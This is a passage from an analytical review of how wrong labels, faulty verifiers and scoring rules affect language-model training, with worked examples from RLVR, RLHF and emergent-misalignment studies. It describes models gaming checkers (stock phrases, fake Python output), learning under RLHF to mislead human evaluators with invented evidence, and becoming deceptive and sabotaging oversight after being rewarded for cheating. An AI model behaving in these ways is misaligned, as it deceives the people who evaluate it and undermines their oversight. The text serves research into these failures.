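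OLR matched or beat both options without any human checks, but the researchers had assigned the wrong answer keys themselves. Real wrong keys probably cluster on difficult or ambiguous problems, where the policy's majority answer is also least reliable. In a 2026 test, such fixes did not make up for wrong answer keys.

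## When wrong rewards slow learning and when they redirect it

A classifier trains on examples collected beforehand, so what it learns can't change which labels are wrong. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces the responses that the verifier grades. If the verifier passes a certain kind of wrong answer, the policy can learn to produce more of them, which raises the false positive rate during training. Whether a verifier error only slows training or redirects it depends largely on whether the policy can make that error more frequent.

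### Random errors and the sign of J

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed the case in which the policy has nothing to exploit, because each error depends only on whether the answer is right. Let w be the probability that the policy answers a given problem wrongly. Right answers earn J more than wrong ones on average, and GRPO divides that gap by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. If training takes small steps with learning rate η, w changes at the rate

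−η × (J / σ) × [w(1 − w)]².

One factor of w(1 − w) arises because a group provides a contrast only if it contains both right and wrong answers. The other arises because a given change in log-odds moves a probability less when the probability is near 0 or 1.

If J is positive, w falls towards 0. If J is 0, w only drifts at random, and if J is negative, w rises towards 1. Random noise that leaves J positive should therefore change how fast the policy learns but not how accurate it eventually becomes.

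Rad and colleagues estimate that training with J = 0.5 takes about twice as many steps. That estimate holds while about half the answers are wrong, but noise also inflates σ on problems that the policy nearly always gets right. With a = b = 0.25, the formula gives 2.4 times as many steps to cut the share of wrong answers from 50% to 10%, and 4.9 times as many to cut it from 50% to 1%. A team with a fixed budget would therefore end up with a less accurate model.

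The analysis treats each problem separately and assumes that the policy sometimes finds a right answer, since training can't reinforce answers that never occur. It also leaves out, at first, the KL penalty, which pulls the policy towards its starting point. With the penalty, the policy settles where this pull balances the rewards, and a smaller J then lowers the final accuracy as well as the speed of learning.

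To test the predictions, Rad and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 10,239 Python problems and flipped the verdicts of the unit tests at random. They ran each setting five times, with two passes through the problems per run. The table shows the share of 594 held-out problems that the model solved on its first attempt. Before training, it solved 12.8%.

| J | a | b | Solved after training |
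|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changes at J = 0, as predicted. The formula also explains why false positives did more damage than false negatives at J = 0.3. When 87% of answers are wrong, σ is 0.19 with only false negatives and 0.44 with only false positives, so learning starts more than twice as fast in the first case. Rad and colleagues instead link the difference to their formula for late training, but that formula predicts better results with only false positives, and that setting did worse.

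The collapse at J = −0.1 is much larger than the formula suggests for a J so close to zero. Rad and colleagues point out that responses may have grown longer and hit the length limit, where they earned no reward, and this would have added false negatives. Every run stopped after 1,410 steps, so the experiment can't show whether the noisy runs would have caught up.

### Errors that a policy can trigger

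In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues compared random errors with systematic ones. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, to train two models on sums of decimal numbers, which a program can check exactly, and planted errors in the checker. The table gives first-attempt accuracy on 500 new sums after 500 training steps.

| Error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
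|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Random, a = 0.50 | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Random, b = 0.50 | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula layout | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects right answers that lack that layout | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
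| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic false negatives did about as much harm as random noise. A policy that loses reward for using one layout can switch to another and then learn the sums normally. Egashira and colleagues say both kinds of error delay learning, although OLMo was still 13.5 points behind after 500 steps with random false negatives.

Systematic false positives caused the other two patterns. When the checker accepted answers within 10% of the truth, both models learned to give approximate answers. By about step 50 nearly every response earned the reward, so GRPO had almost no reward differences to learn from and accuracy stopped rising. When the word "Certainly" triggered the false positives, the models opened with it and then worked through the sum properly, and accuracy also plateaued. Even the gains before the plateau may not reflect much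 new skill, because training tends to make outputs less random, and the untrained Qwen model solves 53.3% of the sums when it samples its words less randomly.

When the rewarded word was "python", the models wrote imitation Python code rather than just inserting the word, and they invented the code's output because they couldn't run it. The checker rewarded this whole way of answering, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

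### Why the average error rate did not predict the outcome

In the "python" experiment, the checker never rejected a right answer. So b was 0 and J was 1 − a, which cannot be negative. Under the formula for random errors, accuracy should never have fallen.

Suppose that 10% of responses contain imitation code and 2% of those are right, while 20% of the other responses are right. The checker then accepts 12% of wrong answers, which gives a J of 0.88, better than many real verifiers. But every response with imitation code gets a reward of 1, while the others get 0.2 on average. A right answer without the code also gets 1, but each problem needs its own calculation, whereas the code works on every problem. The policy therefore learns to write imitation code, which is easier than solving the problems.

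Egashira and colleagues measure how a habit relates to the real task by its conditional advantage, the average advantage that responses with the trigger would have received from an exact checker. It is positive if those responses are right more often than average. They trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a checker that accepted any response containing a particular three-word phrase. Four of the runs show the pattern:

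| Phrase | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

The top two phrases are about equally bad signs, but only the common one caused a collapse when rewarded, in which the model repeated its instructions instead of answering. The rarer phrase disappeared before the false rewards could make it more common. The bottom two are part of correct working, so rewarding them led to a plateau.

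Two further tests show that the initial error rate can be misleading. In one, the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the true value, which halved the range of accepted wrong answers. Final accuracy was worse than with the full range, especially for OLMo, probably because the models learned to overestimate or underestimate. In the other, the checker rejected every right answer written in English. Its false negative rate started close to 1, so J started close to zero, but both models recovered, Qwen by switching to Chinese and OLMo by adding repetitive English words that caused the language detector to make mistakes.

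A policy can exploit a reward error only if it produces the output that triggers it. An instruction-tuned model never wrote the word "python" in training, so falsely rewarding that word did it no harm. When "python" earned a false reward only half the time, the base models stopped exploiting it and learned almost normally. Using the exact checker at every tenth step mostly prevented the plateaus, but preventing the collapse required using it at every second step. The main results also held for a model with 32 billion parameters. However, these experiments all used planted errors on one arithmetic task, and real verifiers probably have several weaknesses at once.

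### Flipped verdicts and wrong answer keys

Two papers seem to conflict on how much noise RLVR can tolerate. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) reports small losses at moderate error rates, while *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) reports substantial losses.

Plesner and colleagues trained models on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each, and scored them on 90 others, mainly by the share of tests passed. The model wrote 16 programs for each problem. In the main experiment, each time a problem came up, the researchers flipped every test result for all 16 programs together with a given probability. With Qwen3 8B, the average score late in training was 89.0% without noise, 88.4% with 20% flips, 87.0% with 30%, 80.6% with 40% and 35.5% with 50%. Each setting had only three to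 six runs, and the interval for 20% flips runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the data do not rule out a noticeable loss.

At the same 10% rate, flips that affected one program at a time did more damage than flips shared by the whole group. The table shows the best score reached in training.

| What the researchers flipped, 10% of the time | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.0% | 90.5% |
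| Every result in the group | 89.1% | 90.0% |
| One test, for every program in the group | 89.3% | 89.1% |
| Every test, for one program | 86.4% | 86.6% |
| One test, for one program | 85.4% | 87.5% |

Most of these figures come from one or two runs, but the pattern has a plausible explanation. When two of eight responses are right, each normally scores +1.73 and each wrong response scores −0.58. If every verdict in the group flips, the right responses score −1.73 and the wrong ones +0.58. If 20% of groups are flipped this way, the average score is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of its usual size, which is J, and it keeps the correct sign. If all eight responses are right, flipping the whole group has no effect because the rewards remain equal. Flipping a single verdict in that group gives one response −2.65 and the others +0.38, even though all eight are right.

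Gupta and Joshi report similar tolerance in an experiment by Lv and colleagues. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% without noise. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, where J is still 0.4, so the analysis by Rad and colleagues doesn't fit every model.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. With a judge of 30 billion parameters, the best score was 87.1%. With a judge of 4 billion, the score peaked at 70.4% early in training and then fell to 65.2%, while the judge's rewards kept rising. Each judge was used in only one run, but the result with the smaller judge looks much more like the effect of the exploitable errors in the arithmetic experiments than the effect of random flips.

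Zhu and Kang changed the answer keys rather than the verdicts. In an earlier study, Shao and colleagues had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems whose keys were supposedly all wrong answers from the same model, and its MATH-500 score came within 5 points of the score from clean training. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of those keys by hand and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and some keys were right but in a different format.

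They then had GPT-5 Pro list the valid answers to each problem and removed the 16.4% of problems whose key matched one, which left 12,769. Some of the removed keys were probably wrong, since GPT-5 Pro makes mistakes. The figure is hard to reconcile with the hand check, because if 16.4% of the keys were correct, a random sample of 20 would include 8 or more correct ones only about 1% of the time.

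The model trained on the remaining wrong keys scored lower than the one trained on clean data, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME competition problems and 8.5 on AMC problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in a box. It solved more problems than the untrained model on the first attempt, but fewer when allowed several attempts.

The loss grew with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. If the increase is roughly linear, removing 16.4% of the keys would account for only about 1.5 points. Differences in the training set-up may therefore explain part of the gap between Zhu and Kang's result and the earlier one.

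The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. At 10% noise, Zhu and Kang's loss of 1.5 points lies well inside Plesner and colleagues' interval, which runs from a loss of 3.0 to a gain of 1.8. At 50%, the random flips did far more damage than the wrong keys. Flipping half of all test results at random makes J = 0 on every problem, so the results no longer indicate which programs are correct, but when half the keys are wrong, the other half still give exact rewards.

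Zhu and Kang object to experiments with random flips because real rule-based checkers are deterministic. A checker with a wrong key gives the same wrong verdict every time. Plesner and colleagues drew new flips at each encounter, and they say that their experiments do not model persistent blind spots. The papers also differ in task, model and number of runs, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of persistence. Isolating it would require training the same model on the same problems with the same share of errors, once with fixed errors and once with new ones each time.

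### Wrong keys that match the model's own mistakes

Calculating J for a single problem shows how a wrong key can reinforce a mistake rather than just waste the problem. Suppose the policy gives the right answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, and other wrong answers 25% of the time. If the key contains the common wrong answer, the checker rejects every right answer, so b = 1. It accepts 45 of every 70 wrong answers, so a = 0.64 and J = −0.64, which means training on this problem makes the mistake more common.

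If the policy never gives the answer in the key, a and J are both 0 and the policy learns nothing from the problem. Yang and colleagues call such a key inactive, and they call a key active when it matches a mistake the policy makes.

Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys came from the model being trained, so they were all active at the start. During training, the model earned an average reward 149% higher than with correct keys, because reproducing its own mistakes was easier than finding right answers. Its outputs also became less varied. Real data sets can have the same problem if the answer keys were written by a similar model or by a person who made the same mistakes.

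One of Zhu and Kang's results doesn't fit this explanation. When they used random numbers as keys, the model's accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below its level before training, although few of its answers could have matched the keys. The cause may be GRPO's scaling. With random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, a guess occasionally matches the key, and GRPO gives a single match among 16 responses a score of +3.87 and each miss −0.26. A policy could learn from these matches to guess instead of working out the answer.

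Zhu and Kang also tested five changes to GRPO with 50% wrong keys. Dr. GRPO and truncated importance sampling reduce other biases in the updates, while DAPO and SAPO change how training selects or limits updates. They gave the fifth method, the forward correction by Cai and colleagues, the true noise rates. None was consistently better than ordinary GRPO, and all ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with clean keys.

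The failure of the forward correction is unsurprising, because it applies one pair of error rates to all problems. Here J is 1 on half the problems and zero or negative on the rest, so no single adjustment can work for both halves. The comparison did not include methods that replace suspect keys, such as the label refinement that Yang and colleagues tested.

The strongest evidence that this matters in practice comes from keys with accidental errors made during ordinary annotation work. Zhu and Kang found that 372 of 600 training examples (62%) from BIRD, the benchmark for database queries, needed correcting. They trained five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters on the original and corrected versions, and tested them on questions whose answers had also been corrected. Training on the original examples lowered accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points. Forward correction did not reliably help and left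 models 5.1 to 16.3 points behind. The loss from these accidental errors was about as large as with the artificial keys.

### Lenient tests and lenient judges

Natural false positives do not always redirect a policy. Gupta and Joshi summarise an experiment by Zhang on leaky unit tests, which pass some incorrect programs. The original tests for the problems that Plesner and colleagues used accepted 15.3% of the programs that a more thorough set rejected, although inspection suggested that only about half of those programs were wrong. Training with the leaky tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points, but held-out accuracy changed by only 0.20.

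More lenient tests would be expected to raise the reward even if the policy learns nothing different. The arithmetic experiments suggest why accuracy hardly changed. A program that wrongly passes is usually close to correct but misses some unusual input, which differs from problem to problem. Unlike with the imitation code, there may have been no single habit that the policy could use to earn false rewards on every problem. This explanation is untested. A team that saw only the rising reward would have overestimated how much the model had improved.

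Some language models used as judges accept empty or formulaic answers, so the same kind of answer can earn a reward on every problem. Gupta and Joshi report that five of the ten training runs in one set collapsed, mostly into empty outputs.

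## Effects beyond the mislabelled task

Wrong labels and scores can change how a model argues, when it admits ignorance or how it behaves on unrelated topics. These effects are harder to notice than a policy's collapse into empty outputs, and some of them raise the measured score.

### Wrong answers that pass inspection

If evaluators approve wrong answers that look right, training can improve only how the answers look. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, which they describe as the first systematic study of the problem.

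The study used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a Python program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

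For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. For programming, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests, which imitates the simple checks people tend to write.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
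|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly changed. The last column is the false positive rate, a, for questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the rise. Evaluators also spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540), so laziness can't explain it either. Training a model can therefore raise a human judge's false positive rate, as it can a verifier's.

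The evaluators' comments suggest how this happened. After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test an evaluator wrote. In one pair of wrong programs, the later one did better on the evaluator's tests but passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier one.

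Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that ordinary RLHF produced these results. They found that the training code cut each story to a few hundred tokens, which left 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable, according to GPT-4o. The policy therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly. The reward model received no story at all, so it could score only how good an argument sounded.

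They reran the reading task with the general reward model, gave both models the full story, switched to a newer policy model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text clearly prevented learning, but this result doesn't support their stronger claim that it fully explains the reward hacking. They did not repeat the human study.

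Wen and colleagues defend the set-up as realistic in a reply printed in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They argue that teams with limited computing power often cut long inputs, and that people supervising a model can't check every long article. That describes some real training, but it is narrower than a claim about RLHF in general.

The challenge does not refute the measured rise in false positives, but the inference that standard RLHF would cause a similar rise is now weak for the reading task. The inference is somewhat stronger for programming, because the code cut only about a third of the problem descriptions and the critics would be surprised if that explained most of the effect. The critics also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, which is consistent with the GPT-4o episode and the shopping chatbots in RLHS.

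### Guessing under right-or-wrong grading

A scoring rule can encourage confident falsehoods even if every answer is marked correctly. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) considers tests that give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while saying "I don't know" earns none. The highest-scoring strategy is therefore never to abstain, and training a model to score well under this rule pushes it towards that strategy.

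They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold t, and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If p is the chance of being right, an answer then earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is above t.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
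| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

(The paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. On the other 40, the first says "I don't know" and the second guesses, getting 10 right and 30 wrong. If each right answer earns one point and wrong answers carry no penalty, the second model scores 70 and the first scores 60. A one-point penalty for each wrong answer lowers the second model's score to 40 and leaves the first model's unchanged.

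This is a fault of the scoring rule, not a flipped label. The rule gives a false answer and an admission of ignorance the same score, although the designer presumably prefers the admission. The answer key is right, the checker makes no mistakes, and a and b are both zero, so neither relabelling nor the corrections for known error rates would change anything.

The same thing would happen in GRPO. Suppose a group of eight responses contains one lucky guess, three wrong guesses and four admissions of ignorance. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the lucky guess gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven responses each get −0.38, so training discourages the admissions as strongly as the falsehoods. If wrong guesses earn −3 instead, the lucky guess gets +1.26, each wrong guess −1.26 and each admission +0.63.

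Label errors can strengthen the incentive to guess. Several benchmarks use a language model as the grader, and Kalai and colleagues note that such graders sometimes mark a wrong bluff as correct. If a grader passes 20% of wrong answers, a guess with a 30% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44, compared with 0.3 under an accurate grader.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. Together with the proof, this count establishes that guessing scores better than abstaining on most tests. This may explain why models still make things up, but that is an inference, because the researchers did not train the same model with and without credit for abstaining. The explanation also assumes that developers choose models and training methods for their benchmark scores,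 which is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument and extends it to reward models that favour confident answers, but doesn't test it independently.

Grading is not the only source of such errors. The paper also argues that a model trained on text with no mistakes would still produce falsehoods about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong before any further training.

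Kalai and colleagues argue that the main benchmarks have to change, because a few special tests for made-up facts can't outweigh the many tests that reward guessing. A model with a search engine still has an incentive to guess whenever the search finds nothing useful. They concede that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" is crude, since some errors are worse than others and people express doubt in many ways.

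How well a penalty works also depends on how closely the model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that acts 90% sure but is right only 60% of the time will still answer at t = 0.75, and will lose 0.6 points per question on average.

### From wrong answers in one field to misbehaviour in others

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o, after further training on insecure code, gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. The behaviour goes well beyond the errors in the training data, since none of the examples recommended crime or violence.

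In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI paper, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training models on bad advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Then they trained copies of GPT-4o on one kind of answer from one field and asked each copy 44 unrelated questions. A copy trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. Training on wrong answers led to such replies in every field, while training on correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

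The researchers also mixed correct and wrong answers, keeping the total at 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but for code the share had to reach 75%. These are the lowest shares at which the researchers detected a change using their 44 questions, so smaller shares are not necessarily safe.

The researchers examined the models' internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, which splits it into many separate features. One feature, which is strongest in text spoken by morally dubious characters, was already more active when only 5% of the data was wrong and measured misalignment was still zero. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed misbehaviour in the retrained copies, which is good evidence that the feature affects behaviour. These results fit the explanation that wrong answers bring out a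 villainous character learned from ordinary text, but the researchers offer that explanation only as plausible.

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, trained GPT-4o on mixtures with 10% to 90% wrong answers about code, finance, health and law. Their graphs show no effect of wrong code on moral behaviour, and a noticeable effect in the other fields only when more than 75% of the answers were wrong. But they claim in their conclusion that safety fell dramatically at 10%, and in their abstract that 10% to 25% damaged performance in the field but not moral behaviour. The graphs are better evidence, and in them the threshold for health is far above the 25% that Wang and colleagues found. The two teams used different data and judges, so there is probably no single threshold.

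Several results limit the claim. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found a consistent effect in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large. Misalignment tended to appear after the model had mastered the training task, so stopping training early avoided it in most cases and kept over 90% of the task performance. Wang and colleagues used 120 examples of secure code to remove nearly all the misalignment caused by insecure code, and correct health advice worked almost as well. Adding unrelated conversations to the harmful data is less reliable, and did not eliminate the misalignment in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025).

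Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that measured rates of misalignment depend on a small set of questions, the judge and the cut-off, and that a judge may mistake a loss of ability for misalignment. Across 8 models and 13 data sets, they found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) likewise reports that the damage varies across questions, and that the model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicts where it will appear.

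The biggest limit of this evidence for label noise is that the wrong answers in the OpenAI mixtures were deliberate. A language model wrote them on request, so they share a purpose, and perhaps a tone, that an annotator's mistakes would lack. A data set with 25% of its labels wrong by accident might have no such effect.

Reinforcement learning experiments more closely resemble training with a verifier that makes errors. Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for inaccurate answers and again saw misalignment, although they had designed the grader to be wrong. When they trained models to cheat on real coding tasks, the models scored zero on the main misalignment test but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. So wrong rewards can change a model's behaviour outside the task without producing the overtly villainous answers that the standard questions detect.

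### Test labels with the same errors

Tests with reliable labels reveal all the effects described so far. But test labels often come from the same process as the training labels and contain the same errors, so a model scores higher by repeating those errors.

Suppose a wildlife camera has to tell dogs from coyotes, and the annotators labelled every coyote photographed at night as a dog. The test set has 1,000 photos, 100 of which are of coyotes at night. Model A has learned the annotators' mistake, while Model B mostly has not.

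| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the other 900 photos | 855 | 828 |
| Night-time coyotes identified as coyotes | 0 | 80 |
| Accuracy against the labels | 95.5% | 84.8% |
| True accuracy | 85.5% | 90.8% |

A team that trusts the labels will choose the worse model, and a larger test set with the same errors will make the team more confident in that choice. Random errors would be much less harmful. If 10% of the test labels were flipped at random, the models would score about 78% and 83%. Both scores would be too low, but the better model would still score higher.

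The best study of this on real data is Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller's *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021). They used confident learning to find suspect labels in ten well-known data sets, then asked five online workers about each one they checked. On average across the data sets, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. In the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, about 6% were wrong.

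For 1,428 of the ImageNet photos, most workers agreed on a different label. The researchers compared 34 existing models on these photos alone. NASNet, a large network, ranked first against the original labels and 29th against the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, went from last to first. But correcting the labels barely changed the ranking on the whole test set, because these photos made up only 2.9% of it. Their share would have to reach about 9% before ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50.

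The reversal is less clear evidence than it looks. Northcutt and colleagues used ResNet-50 to find the suspect photos, and a photo entered this group only if the workers preferred the label suggested by ResNet-50's predictions. This selection favours ResNet-50, which rose to second place, and probably its close relative ResNet-18. They saw the same pattern on CIFAR-10, but with only 18 corrected photos. They leave the cause open. Large networks may learn the annotators' habits from the training data, or researchers may have picked designs over the years that happened to score well on these particular test labels.

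*The Achilles' Heel of AI* (Cook and Klawa, 2025) tested the mechanism directly by planting the same errors in training and validation labels. It reports that accuracy still looked good with up to 25% of the labels wrong, but it doesn't name the data set or the model, so it adds little to Northcutt and colleagues' results. The RVL-CDIP audit, in which the top score depended on reproducing wrong labels, is stronger evidence.

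A team can detect this kind of damage without relabelling everything if the people who check the test labels don't share the original annotators' habits. With the wildlife camera, Model B would nearly always score higher on 400 randomly chosen, carefully relabelled photos. The random choice matters because a sample of photos where one model disagreed with the labels would favour that model, as probably happened on ImageNet.
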